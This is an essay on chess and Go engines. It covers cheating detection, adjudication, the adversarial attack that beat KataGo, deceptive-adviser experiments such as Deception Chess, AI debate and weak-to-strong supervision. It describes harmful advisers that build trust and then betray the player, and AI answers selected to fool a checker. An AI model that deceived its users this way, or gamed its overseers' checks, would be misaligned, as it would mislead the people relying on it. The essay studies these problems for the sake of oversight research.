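Under a rule against public accusations, a player who honestly suspects an opponent has to rely on officials, who may be slow or may not act at all. Chess.com's handling of Niemann stayed private for two years. But a confidential complaint lets a specialist test the evidence before the accused player's name becomes public. If the specialist finds that the numbers came from a streak picked out after the games were played, nobody's reputation has suffered.

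### Four cases in Go

Go officials faced the same questions with less experience of engines. In 2018 a referee in an online European team league ruled that the Italian amateur Carlo Metta had used the Go engine Leela, because 98 per cent of his moves in part of a game were among Leela's top three choices. The league's appeals commission later cleared him.

A 98 per cent match with an engine's top three moves means little unless we know how often honest players of the same strength choose one of those moves. Suppose 49 of a player's 50 moves match. If an honest player picks one of the top three 80 per cent of the time, and the moves are independent, the chance of at least 49 matches is about one in 5,200. At a rate of 90 per cent, it is about one in 30. The rate could well be that high in a long fight where few moves make sense. Counting the top three choices also hides how often the player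 found the best one.

In 2020, Kim Eun-ji, a 13-year-old South Korean professional, came under suspicion because her moves in an online game closely resembled an engine's. She admitted using one, and the Korea Baduk Association suspended her for a year. Her confession settled the question, but doubt remained in Metta's case because the player denied the charge and the referee had only the moves as evidence.

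In December 2022 the Chinese professional Li Xuanhao beat Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, in the semi-final of the Chunlan Cup, an international tournament. His teammate Yang Dingxin publicly accused him of cheating and challenged him to a match of 20 games in a room with no signal. The Chinese Weiqi Association investigated, found no evidence against Li, and then suspended Yang for six months.

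Li was known for studying with engines, so it was to be expected that his moves would closely resemble theirs. Yang's proposed match would have tested Li's strength under supervision, but it could not have shown what happened in the semi-final. If Li had lost, he might just have been weaker on those days, and if he had won, Yang could still have believed that he had cheated earlier.

The case against Qin Siyue, a 19-year-old Chinese professional, was less open to dispute because officials caught her with a phone during a game at the national championships in December 2024. In 2025 the Chinese Weiqi Association ruled that she had used the phone to consult an engine, took away her professional rank and banned her for eight years.

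### Statistics, devices and confessions

These cases suggest that officials should treat statistics as a reason to look more closely. The grandmaster Igors Rausis raised his rating to almost 2700 in his fifties, and his results made FIDE's fair play officials suspicious. Direct evidence came at a tournament in Strasbourg in 2019, when someone photographed him with a phone in a toilet cubicle and he confessed. FIDE banned him for six years.

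| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Moves and timing | The play would be unusual for an honest player of that strength | The player may have improved, prepared well or been lucky, and rare help may not show |
| A hidden phone or other device | The player could have received help | The device may belong to someone else, or the player may not have used it |
| A confession | The player used an engine, and perhaps when and how | The player may admit only part of it, or confess falsely to get a lighter penalty |

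Officials often have to connect a device with a player. At the Spanish team championship in October 2024, they found a phone in a toilet cubicle that grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko had visited repeatedly during his games, along with a handwritten note asking people not to touch it. They compared the handwriting with his. In 2025 FIDE revoked his grandmaster title and confirmed a ban until October 2026, followed by a suspended year. Officials did not need to calculate how often his moves matched an engine's, and good form could not have explained the phone.

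A confession is stronger evidence if it contains details that investigators can check, such as which games the player cheated in. But Chess.com has offered some players a new account if they admit to cheating, so even an innocent player who expects to lose the argument has a reason to confess. Niemann publicly admitted to less cheating than Chess.com and FIDE's investigators believed he had done.

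The three kinds of evidence are most useful together because they have different weaknesses. Recent improvement can explain a high z-score, and forgetfulness can explain a phone in a jacket pocket, but neither explains both. The combination is weaker if one piece of evidence prompted the search for the other. Officials who search a player ten times because of one high z-score are more likely to find something that looks suspicious than if they had searched everybody equally often.

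### Searching the players

Organisers of top events now try to prevent players from getting help. They search players with metal detectors and scan for devices that transmit or receive signals. They may also watch the toilets and limit contact between players and spectators. If organisers find the device or break the connection, they can stop a player who wants help with only one move as well as one who copies every move.

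A player may also receive help without carrying any device. At the 2010 chess olympiad, a helper in France followed the games of the French player Sébastien Feller online, checked them with an engine and texted moves to the team's coach. The coach passed them on by standing behind particular boards in the hall, so a scan of Feller would have found nothing. The French federation discovered the scheme when one of its officials saw the messages on a phone.

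Delaying the broadcast makes this kind of scheme harder. The Sinquefield Cup introduced a 15-minute delay after Carlsen withdrew in 2022. With that delay, a helper at home usually sees each position after the player has moved. A helper inside the hall can still send out the current position, so organisers also need to watch the spectators and look for transmissions. In Keren's experiment, the helper had to follow the game closely to know when one move would make a difference, and a delay would take away much of that advantage.

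Hikaru Nakamura complained about the anti-cheating measures at the 2026 Candidates tournament, according to The Indian Express. Repeated checks can seriously distract a player who has to concentrate for hours, and a player whom officials single out may feel accused. FIDE has taken a firm line on fair play, which Dana Reizniece, the deputy chair of its management board, called "non-negotiable" when FIDE announced Shevchenko's final punishment in 2025.

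Organisers can meet part of the objection by checking all players the same way and doing as much of the checking as possible before the game. This also protects honest players, since an opponent who loses to a surprising move has less reason to suspect them. Searches during a game are harder to replace, because a player can pick up a phone that somebody hid in the building earlier.

In important online events, organisers ask players to share their screens and set up cameras that show the room. These measures may still miss a second computer or an earpiece, and few people would accept them for a casual game. According to Keren, Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules. At that scale, the site has to rely mainly on moves, timing and other data it can collect automatically, even though such data is least effective at catching players who cheat rarely.

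## Can an engine settle an unfinished or disputed game?

A chess game sometimes has to stop before it is finished because a player dies or withdraws, or because the playing hall closes. In adjudication, a neutral person examines the final position and declares a win or a draw. An engine can now do most of this work in seconds. But in correspondence chess, where players consult engines on every move, a computer's assessment is final only when it comes from a tablebase.

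### Adjudication by strong players

Evening leagues used adjudication because their games often ran past closing time. Organisers often recruited strong masters to adjudicate, and some clubs set aside money for their fees, according to Chessbio's *Adjudication*, an unsigned glossary entry. The adjudicator had to find wins that the players might have missed, so a weaker player's verdict would have had little authority. Many leagues have since adopted time limits that let players finish every game in one session.

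The Correspondence Chess League of America's *Frequently Asked Questions About Adjudication* describes two kinds of verdict. Some are based on definite analysis, such as a forced mate or an ending that textbooks show how to win. Where no such analysis is possible, the adjudicator relies on general principles, and usually awards a win for extra material but not for a better position alone. An adjudicator who applied the rule about material too readily would give White the win in the fortress described earlier, where White is two rooks ahead but can't break through.

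The ICCF requires a player who claims a win to support it with analysis, not just a material count or an engine evaluation. The player has 14 days to send the analysis, and this deadline can be extended once. Under rules introduced in January 2026, "the chess engine says I am winning" is insufficient. Quoting the engine's lines may not be enough unless the player also explains the plan. A player who sends no adequate analysis can claim only a draw and can't appeal. In the fortress, White could not explain how to win because the rooks have nowhere to break through.

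Adjudication has also become more important in correspondence chess. Under the 2026 rules, a dead player's unfinished games go to adjudication if the player had made at least one move and had not already lost a game on time in that event. Under these rules, the ten players who shared the 33rd world title because of Aleksandr Dronov's death would have needed winning positions against him.

### When a proven win is a draw

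When seven or fewer pieces remain, a correspondence player can claim a result through the ICCF server, which looks the position up in a tablebase. ICCF raised the limit from six pieces to seven in 2020. The claim doesn't need the opponent's agreement, and the tablebase result is exact rather than an estimate.

But the proof holds only for the rules used to calculate it. Ordinary chess also has the fifty-move rule, and some wins take longer than it allows. *The 18th Top Chess Engine Championship*, by Haworth and Hernandez, describes a 2020 game in which the engine chess22k had a queen against Combusken's two bishops and a win in 56 moves, but the game was drawn under the rule.

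Some tablebases take the fifty-move rule into account. The Syzygy tablebases, which many engines use, separate ordinary wins from "cursed" wins, which the rule turns into draws. These labels assume that the count of moves since the last capture or pawn move starts at zero. If that count is already at 30, and the winning side needs 25 more moves before the next capture or pawn move, the opponent can claim a draw even in a position labeled an ordinary win.

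In 2013 the guidelines of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allowed no exceptions to the fifty-move rule. By 2015, according to the ICCF's *Team tournament games*, the federation had stopped applying the rule to wins proven by its certified tablebase. The present rules keep that exception, but only for positions the tablebase covers. If eight pieces remain after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, a player can claim a draw even if the next move would lead to a won seven-piece ending. Correspondence players therefore need to set their engines to the rule that applies, and Stockfish has an option for this.

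An engine that assumes the wrong rule can play a losing move in a drawn position. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* describes a game between Defenchess and Arasan that ended under the fifty-move rule, although the tournament's rules said to ignore it in tablebase positions. Shortly before the fiftieth move, Arasan played a king move that was safe if the rule applied and losing if it didn't. Defenchess then received credit as if it had given checkmate, for a tiebreak based on restricting the opponent's moves. This credit earned it promotion ahead of a third engine, Vajolet2.

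### Stopping games between engines

These games took place in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which plays one game at a time, day and night. Games in the final of its 27th season lasted an average of 4 hours and 22 minutes, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). At that rate, a hundred games take about 18 days. The organisers save time by stopping games that neither engine seems able to win.

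Under TCEC's rule for Season 20, a game ends in a draw at move 35 or later if both engines' evaluations have stayed within 0.15 pawns of equality for five moves each. A capture or pawn move restarts the count. An earlier version, still on TCEC's website, set the limit at 0.08. In 2025, a draw rule of this kind ended 47.8 per cent of the games in the top division (*Season 28 premier division statistics*, 2025).

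A forum thread started by MikeGL (2021), in *TCEC*, discusses a game between Leela and Stockfish that ended under the Season 20 rule. Stockfish's evaluation had been 0.00 since move 36. Leela's was 0.17 in its own favor at move 39, then 0.13, 0.13, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.14, and the last of these triggered the rule. Queens and rooks were still on the board, and MikeGL thought the position was unclear.

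Another user, Uri Blass, called the rule unfair because it lets the players' own evaluations decide the result. He added that even an evaluation of 0.00 doesn't mean a draw, since either engine could still make a mistake. Alayan replied that hardly any of the stopped games would have had a winner, especially between the strongest engines, and that playing them out would waste time. Nobody in the thread gave figures, but the organisers could test Alayan's claim by playing out a random sample of stopped games.

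Because both engines have to agree, one engine can't get a draw in a lost position by reporting 0.00. But a programmer could prolong games by making an engine display larger numbers. The meaning of the limit also changes whenever an engine's scale does, as Stockfish's did in September 2026. And Stockfish and Leela aren't fully independent judges, since Leela was used in training Stockfish.

TCEC also used to stop won games, when both engines had shown an advantage of at least ten pawns for five moves each. If both engines misjudged a fortress badly enough, this rule could have turned a draw into a win. The organisers dropped it in Season 20 but continued to stop games when a tablebase gave the result, which in one case cut short a 55-move mate that Defenchess was about to demonstrate. From Season 28 they let engines play out these endings too, and games became longer, according to *Season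 28 entrance league statistics* (2025).

### Scoring a finished game of Go

A game of Go normally ends when both players pass. They then have to agree which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them if play continued. They remove the dead stones and count the score. Strong players seldom disagree, but beginners may not know which stones are dead, and an online opponent may refuse to admit that their own stones are.

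The Online Go Server (OGS) uses KataGo to propose which groups are dead. For example, it can mark a white group as dead if KataGo predicts that Black will own the points under it. The players can correct the marking before they accept the score.

Most errors arise when a game isn't really finished, for example because a border still has a gap or because a group lives if its owner moves first and dies otherwise. Suppose White is six points ahead when both players pass, and both believe that a white group of ten stones is alive. KataGo finds a way to kill it. If the ten stones and the two points they surround go to Black, the margin changes by 24 points and White loses by 18. Black may have been able to kill the group, but didn't see how and had stopped trying. A server that scored the game this way would in effect be giving Black engine help.

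Other disputes begin because a player refuses to pass. A losing player can keep placing useless stones, hoping the opponent will make a mistake or run out of time. A server can track KataGo's estimate of each player's chance of winning and offer to end the game once the winner seems certain. This works well in ordinary games. In the ring attack, however, KataGo's estimate of its own chances often stayed high almost to the end, so this rule could have awarded it games it was about to lose. Players therefore still need a way to appeal to a human moderator.

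### The attack that made KataGo pass too early

Even when nobody disputes which stones are dead, the winner can depend on the scoring rules. The first attack published in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) beat KataGo in more than 99 per cent of games when KataGo didn't search, and in more than half when it searched enough to be nearly superhuman. The adversary secured a small corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed, and the game ended with the scattered stones still in place.

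The researchers scored the games under a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go. These rules don't ask the players which stones are dead. Every stone left on the board counts for its owner, and an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. (The version used with KataGo makes an exception for stones inside areas that are provably safe, but KataGo had passed before securing its area to that standard.)

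A made-up position shows how much this matters. The adversary has 45 stones surrounding 20 empty points in its corner, and 15 stones scattered elsewhere. KataGo, playing White, has 60 stones and 7.5 points of compensation. The other 221 points are empty and touch stones of both colours.

| | Adversary | KataGo | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stones stay on the board | 45 + 20 + 15 = 80 | 60 + 7.5 = 67.5 | Adversary by 12.5 |
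| Players first remove dead stones | 45 + 20 = 65 | 60 + 15 + 221 + 7.5 = 303.5 | KataGo by 238.5 |

Critics objected that the attack on KataGo exploited a technicality. They argued that human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, and KataGo would have won easily. They saw no evidence that KataGo had misjudged the position, since a strong player would also have considered the game over.

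The researchers replied that they had configured KataGo to play under these computer rules and had scored the games by them. Under this kind of scoring, a stone placed in one's own territory is still worth a point, so KataGo could have kept playing and captured the scattered stones without losing points, as a person who knew the rules would have done.

The reply shows that KataGo did lose these games, because it passed when it needed to play on. But the critics were right that these losses are weak evidence of how well it can tell living stones from dead ones. The ring attack avoids the dispute because the adversary captures KataGo's stones and wins under either method of scoring.

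### Best play and likely play

Adjudicators can ask what would happen with best play or what these two players would probably have done. A tablebase answers the first question, and Alayan relies on the second to defend the draw rule. The answers can differ widely in human games. Grandmasters score about 76 per cent from positions evaluated at +1.50, so an adjudicator who awards a grandmaster the full point there takes almost a quarter of a point from the opponent's expected score.

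When a player runs out of time, chess law uses neither standard. Under FIDE's Laws of Chess, that player loses if any series of legal moves, however absurd, could end with the opponent giving checkmate. Otherwise the game is a draw. Suppose a player with a king and rook runs out of time against a king and knight. The ending is usually a draw with best play, and the player with the rook would hardly ever lose it in practice. But a knight can give mate if the other king goes into a corner and its own rook blocks its escape, so the player with the rook loses. The arbiter doesn't have to judge how well either side would have played.

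Officials sometimes have to judge an unfinished game when the clock adds no time after each move. FIDE's *Arbiters Manual 2024* (2024) includes guidelines for such games. If the organisers have adopted them, a player with less than two minutes left can claim a draw on the grounds that the opponent is making no effort to win or can't win by normal means.

US Chess had a similar rule that let a player claim a draw for "insufficient losing chances". The claim was valid if a club player rated between 1400 and 1599 would have less than a 10 per cent chance of losing the position to a master when both had plenty of time. An arbiter at the board therefore had to estimate a win probability for players of specified strengths. US Chess has since removed the claim from its standard rules and kept it as an optional variation. A clock that adds a few seconds per move makes the claim largely unnecessary,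 because a player with an easy draw has time to prove it.

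## Can a weaker player check a stronger adviser?

People who use an engine to review a game or claim a win assume that nobody built it to mislead them. That assumption is reasonable for Stockfish or KataGo, since anyone can read the code and compare the moves with those of other engines. But because players have relied on this assumption, their decades of trust in engines are no evidence that they could detect a dishonest one. If someone altered an engine to recommend one losing move per game, always in a position too complicated for its user, the user would probably attribute the losses to strong opponents.

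Experiments on advice in chess have also tended to use honest advice. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes one with about 300 players from 55 countries, which used chess partly because players trust AI recommendations in the game and those recommendations are exceptionally accurate. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (2024), a working paper from Lancaster University, tournament players evaluated positions from past games and could revise their evaluations after seeing outside advice. Most stuck to their first opinion. According to Lancaster University's *Why don’t we listen to experts?*, ignoring the advice hurt the weaker players, who had the most to gain from it, while the best players were the most likely to follow it when it helped. If recognising good advice already takes skill at the game, a weak player should find it even harder to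 spot bad advice that someone designed to look good.

### Advisers that may want the player to lose

In 2020 Miller and colleagues proposed training chess advisers to find out how hard it is for a weaker player to check a stronger adviser. They had in mind an "oracle", their term for a future AI system that is far more capable than its users and can only send them messages. The users would not know whether it was trying to help them.

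The design needs four programs: a player, an opponent of equal strength, a helpful adviser trained to make the player win, and a harmful adviser trained to make the player lose. Both advisers get far more computing power than the player. Before each game, the player is randomly assigned one of the advisers. It is given the odds of getting each one but isn't told which it has. Before every move, the adviser sends a message, which may contain one move, several moves, or moves with reasons. The opponent trains separately, without any information about the advisers, so it can't adapt its play to them. Training takes millions of games, so the player has to be a program at first, but people could take its place later.

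Miller and colleagues suggest testing whether advice changes the player's move by having the player commit to a move before it reads the adviser's message. It may then only keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) uses a similar comparison outside chess, in which people answered questions before and after talking to an adviser that might have been told to mislead them.

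The researchers most wanted to know how likely a helpful adviser has to be before listening pays. For a player who can't judge the advice at all, the answer depends on three expected scores: *b* for playing alone, *f* for following a helpful adviser and *h* for following a harmful one. If *q* is the chance that the adviser is helpful, blind obedience pays when

q > (b − h) / (f − h)

Suppose the player scores 0.5 alone, 0.95 with help and 0.05 with sabotage. Ignoring all the advice then beats following all of it when *q* is below a threshold of 50 per cent. Miller and colleagues would set *q* below that threshold, because a player who still gains from the advice there must be telling some of the good from the bad. A player who stopped listening only when *q* fell below 20 per cent would encourage them more than one who stopped at 40 per cent.

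The test fails in a nearly lost position. If the player's expected score is 0.05 alone, 0.6 with help and 0 with sabotage, blind obedience gives a higher expected score once *q* exceeds about 8 per cent, because the player has little left to lose. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the player's winning chances, or using a version of Go in which the player tries to maximise the final score and can always lose more points.

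An obvious blunder would expose the harmful adviser, so it has to recommend mostly good moves and then a losing one that looks good to this player. To do this, it must understand how people see chess, as well as chess itself. If it helps too much beforehand, the player may reach a position that is easy to win without advice. The helpful adviser has difficulties too, because the best move can look absurd to a weaker player, and a harmful adviser can send any message that a helpful one can.

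A record of good advice is weak evidence of honesty. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be helpful or harmful, and that a helpful adviser always recommends a good move while a harmful one does so 95 per cent of the time. After 20 good recommendations, the chance that the adviser is helpful is 1/(1 + 0.95<sup>20</sup>), or about 74 per cent. If a harmful adviser instead saves its only bad move for move 21, the first 20 recommendations don't help distinguish it from a helpful one.

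Nobody seems to have published a run of the full design. The nearest thing to it is a pair of games between people.

### The Deception Chess games

In October 2023 Zane, a user of the forum LessWrong, asked for volunteers for games in which a weak player gets advice from three stronger ones, two of whom are lying. *Deception Chess* is his account of the first game. The player, Alex, played at very roughly 850 on the US Chess rating scale, and the advisers at about 1550. The opponent was the engine Komodo 12 at a setting that Chess.com rates 1600, though Zane thought it played at 1200 to 1300. Zane was the honest adviser, and two users called Aphyer and Adam were the liars. All four discussed the moves in one online chat. They had three hours for the whole game and used about two and a half.

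Alex won, though by the Elo formula a player rated 850 should score only about 9 per cent against one rated 1250. The advice therefore probably helped him, even though two of his three advisers were lying. He judged the moves rather than the advisers, took unanimous advice as a strong signal, and avoided positions that looked risky. He found it much easier to compare the suggested moves than to find the best move himself.

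However, Alex didn't find out whom to trust. At the end he put 70 per cent on Aphyer being the honest adviser. Aphyer had planned to give good advice until late in the game and then betray him, but Komodo collapsed too early. On move 21, Zane and Adam both favoured an active queen move. Aphyer also thought it was best, but to lead Alex away from it he made up a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex played a quieter move, and the engine later showed that the danger was real, so Aphyer's lie had saved him from a serious mistake that the honest adviser was recommending. Later Zane suggested a pawn advance that would have led to a simple winning ending, but it involved a sacrifice, and the others were too suspicious to accept it. Miller and colleagues had predicted that a helpful adviser would have this trouble.

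Max, who lost the second game, was new to chess, and his advisers were all rated around 1900 on Chess.com. His opponent was Komodo 10, with an official rating of 1400. Max sometimes misread the chess notation, and the group ran short of time. On move 22, White's queen was attacking Max's queen, and one of the liars told him to ignore this and take a rook in the corner with his knight. The honest adviser insisted that the capture was a horrible blunder. Max took the rook at once, White took his queen, and he was checkmated twelve moves later. After the game, he said he was sure that the adviser who had proposed the capture was a liar. Alex, by contrast, had won the first game despite trusting the wrong person most.

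Zane thought the short time limit and confusion over notation had distorted the result. A commenter objected that people who rely on AI advice will also be hurried and confused, so the test should include both conditions. Another replied that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. More games could settle this, with some beginners getting three honest advisers and others playing alone. Reliably detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in average score between the two groups would take roughly 400 games in each. Zane organised only these two games, with different players, opponents and advisers, so they show that a weak player can win or lose under such conditions, but not how often. He has since suggested that language models with access to engines of various strengths could play all the roles, which would make large numbers of games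 practical.

### A refutation that an amateur can follow

Max could have seen what was wrong with his capture by looking one move ahead. Engines give this kind of reason as a principal variation, the line of play they calculate as best for both sides. A weaker player can play through the line and ask at each of their own turns whether another move would have helped, though they can't check the evaluation itself. The line is stronger evidence when it leaves them fewer choices.

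In the position below, which uses the same letters as the fortress diagram, it is White's turn.

```
8  . . . r . . k .
7  p . . . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . r . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . P P P
1  R . R . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

One adviser tells White to take the pawn on a7 with the rook from a1. Nothing protects the pawn, so the advice looks sound. A second adviser objects that Black then wins by moving the rook from d5 to d1. White can check the objection in three steps:

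1. The rook on d1 gives check. White's king can't move, because its own pawns occupy the squares in front of it and the rook attacks the squares on both sides. No white piece can step in between. The only legal move is to take the rook with the one on c1.
2. Black's other rook comes down from d8 and takes on d1, again with check.
3. White's last rook is on a7 and can neither capture nor block. It is checkmate.

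If that rook had stayed on a1, it could have recaptured on d1 and White would have won a rook. Anyone who knows how rooks and kings move can confirm all this. The second adviser's strength and honesty don't matter, because White has one legal reply to the first check and none to the second.

Most refutations involve more than one line of play, but an engine's principal variation shows only one. The side carrying out the refutation needs just one good move at each turn, but it must have an answer to everything the other side might try. If the defender has three sensible replies at each of two turns, there are nine lines to check, and at five turns there are 243.

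### A reason that lies too deep

Another LessWrong user ran into this limit a month after Zane's appeal. In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) posted two chess positions, each with a debate between two imaginary AI advisers, one truthful and one deceptive. He wrote both advisers' arguments himself. In the second debate, readers could question both advisers before choosing a move.

White had to decide whether to advance the h-pawn one square or two. The truthful side recommended one square. The deceptive side claimed that the pawn had to go two squares at once. It also claimed that Black couldn't reply by taking White's pawn on g4, because White would then win material with a bishop check followed by a knight check. A reader questioned both sides at length, even trying to bluff them, and then chose the two-square advance, 75 per cent confident that he had picked the honest side.

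Stockfish gave White +2 after the one-square advance and −2 after the other. By the Lichess formula in the second section, White's expected score drops from 68 to 32 per cent. The deceptive side had promised a real gain of material, but Black was winning anyway. The reader then studied the line with Stockfish and, twelve half-moves in, still couldn't see why Black was winning. He said he would never have found it in a real game.

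The truthful side had almost given him the reason. When discussing another move, it described nearly the same sequence and explained that White would win material but Black's knight would be very strong and White's rooks would be of little use. A strong player can weigh that against the extra material, but a weaker one has to trust someone else's judgment, and a deceptive adviser can make such claims just as fluently. Willis thought that asking the truthful side directly about the capture on g4 would have revealed the disagreement, but he left open which side the reader would then have believed.

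In the first debate, three of the five people who answered chose the deceptive side's move, including a player rated 2100 by US Chess. This is weak evidence about deception because the two moves were close in strength. One of the two who chose correctly gave a reason unrelated to the arguments. The better move looked less natural than the alternative, so this person guessed that Willis had found it with a computer. The other, rated about 1400, distrusted the deceptive side in both debates because it had left out obvious replies by the opponent. A weak player can look for such omissions without knowing which reply is best.

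A weaker player can also run the consistency checks described earlier without understanding the position, but a deceptive adviser can pass them by repeating the same false evaluation.

### Debate between two strong players

Willis took his title from a proposal in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In the proposal, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person who couldn't answer it alone decides which made the better case. Chess illustrates why a judge weaker than the debaters might be enough.

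Suppose someone claims that White can force a win within ten half-moves. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 30<sup>10</sup> lines to check, or about 590 trillion. In a debate, one player defends the claim by choosing White's moves, and the other attacks it by choosing Black's. They play a single line of ten half-moves, and the judge looks only at the final position. If the claim is true, a perfect defender wins whatever the attacker tries. If it is false, a perfect attacker can avoid losing within the ten half-moves. The judge never sees the other lines, but knows that the attacker was trying to refute the claim and chose Black's strongest moves.

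In the example from the first section, a judge who can only count material could settle whether the knight fork wins a piece. The attacker can save the rook or the bishop, and the defender takes the other. If the defender instead claims that taking the pawn with the queen wins a pawn, the attacker takes the queen with the rook, the defender recaptures the rook, and the judge counts a net loss of three points for the defender.

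Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises. If both debaters play optimally, a judge who can carry out only quick checks can get the right answer to any question in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The judge's checking time has the same limit. PSPACE includes questions of the form "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a move…", provided that the chain isn't too long.

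The attacker finds the weak point for the judge. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them false. A judge who checks ten steps at random finds the false one only 10 per cent of the time, but if the attacker points to it, one check is enough. For a single adviser with no attacker, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that people accept a claim only if it passes checks with a known limit on how often a false claim gets through. If each of ten independent checks lets a false claim through half the time, the claim will pass all ten about once in 1,000 times. Verifying checkmate is more reliable still, since it never passes a false claim. But it is hard to think of a check with a known limit for the claim that White's rooks have little to do.

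The theorem assumes optimal play, and real debaters may miss the refutation. If Stockfish and Leela debated the fortress in which White is two rooks ahead, both might agree that White is winning, and the judge would hear no objection. Before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary, neither of two debating copies of KataGo would have raised the ring attack. The judge would also hear no objection if the debaters secretly cooperated.

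The judge must also get the final position right. A judge who counts material would award the fortress to White, and in Willis's position twelve half-moves were not enough to reach a position the reader could judge. Being usually right doesn't help the judge much, because a dishonest debater will steer for positions the judge gets wrong. Guid and Bratko's weaker engine could rank champions stronger than itself as long as its mistakes were independent of theirs, but a debater who knows the judge's weaknesses removes that independence.

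### Weak judges in experiments

Most tests of debate have used questions and answers instead of chess. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarizes several studies in which human and AI judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. Many of the human judges' errors came from an adviser who obscured the relevant evidence.

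*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used language models as both debaters and judges. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, but on some kinds of task they did about as well answering the questions themselves. In another version, the adviser or one of the debaters chose which answer to defend. Judges did slightly better with the single adviser than with a debate when that choice was right, but much worse when it was wrong. Debate is therefore worth having only if the adviser might be wrong or dishonest. Stockfish is nearly always right, so its user would gain little from hearing a second engine argue the opposite.

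The same study gave the debaters Elo ratings based on how well they argued, and found that stronger debaters made the judges somewhat more accurate. The effect was fairly weak, but it is encouraging because more persuasive debaters could just as well have misled the judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight as a contest between players with Elo-like ratings, in which the overseer becomes less likely to win as the system it oversees grows stronger.

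### Training a strong model on weak labels

A weak judge can also train a strong system by supplying the answers the system learns from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family. One of the three kinds of task was chess puzzles from Lichess, where the models had to name the first move of the solution.

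The researchers first trained a small model on correct solutions and had it label new puzzles, including many that it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct solutions, to see how well it could do. They measured success by the share of the gap that the weak labels had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

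Suppose the weak model solves 20 per cent of puzzles, the large model trained on correct solutions solves 60 per cent, and the student trained on weak labels solves 36 per cent. The student has recovered 16 points of the 40-point gap between the other two, or 40 per cent. A student that copies its supervisor's every answer, including the mistakes, recovers none of the gap.

A large student model can do better than its labels because it has already learned a good deal of chess from its training text, and the labels may only have to show it what the task is. Some of the supervisor's mistakes are also hard for it to imitate, because they follow no pattern it would recognise.

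On chess puzzles, this worked only when supervisor and student were close in size. Burns and colleagues report that the recovered share could then exceed 40 per cent. It was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. On language tasks, the share rose with the size of the student and was often above 50 per cent for the largest students. For predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, it was usually about 10 per cent.

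Since small steps worked in chess and large ones didn't, the researchers tried several small steps in a row. The weakest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on through two intermediate sizes. This improved the chess results considerably, especially for the largest students, but it helped little on the language tasks and not at all on the chatbot answers.

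The models are now several generations old, and no later study seems to have repeated the chess part with stronger ones. Burns and colleagues also point out ways their set-up may be too easy. Their models had been trained on a great deal of text by people who were good at these tasks, but a superhuman system's knowledge might come from elsewhere and be harder to bring out. Human supervisors' mistakes may also be easier to imitate than a small model's. And the students had no reason to hide what they knew, whereas a harmful chess adviser of the kind Miller and colleagues describe would know the best move and recommend another.

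*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) combines the two approaches. A weak model reads a critic's argument and then labels a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, so that the labels can serve as rewards in training. As the title indicates, the argument improves the labels. Researchers could run the same test in chess on a stronger model's recommended moves, using Stockfish, or a tablebase in simple endings, to count how often the judge rewarded a losing move.

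## Does the trust that engines earned carry over to checkers of AI reasoning?

Chess players rely on engines they could never beat. People might supervise AI systems in the same way, by using a trusted program to check reasoning that they can't check themselves. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People came to trust engines whose judgement they could not match.
2. That trust was mostly deserved.
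3. Developers could build a comparable checker for AI reasoning.
4. People could therefore rely on that checker too.

Chess players used engines for more than two decades while the best of them could still match the programs. Strong players learned from experience which positions engines misjudged before they lost the ability to overrule them. Go players had only a year or two, and the weakness behind the ring attack on KataGo then went unnoticed for years. Two games are too few to prove that the slower change in chess helped. But experts who can still refute a program are best placed to find its errors, and in mathematics they may not have long to do so. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that leading mathematicians at a London meeting in October 2026 were already nostalgic for the beginning of that year, when people still led all the research.

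Whether engines deserved this trust depends on the question they are used to answer. They are very good at judging which of two moves is better in a normal game. They are less reliable about fortresses, and even a correct evaluation misleads people who take it as proof of cheating.

The reliability of engines also doesn't show that checkers of AI reasoning are reliable. Someone who reviews a game with Stockfish didn't choose the moves to fool Stockfish. But developers may select for answers that fool a checker if they train an AI system on the checker's verdicts or let the system try again until the checker accepts. Suppose a checker accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers. If a system submits 20 wrong answers, each with an independent chance of being accepted, the probability that the checker accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 per cent.

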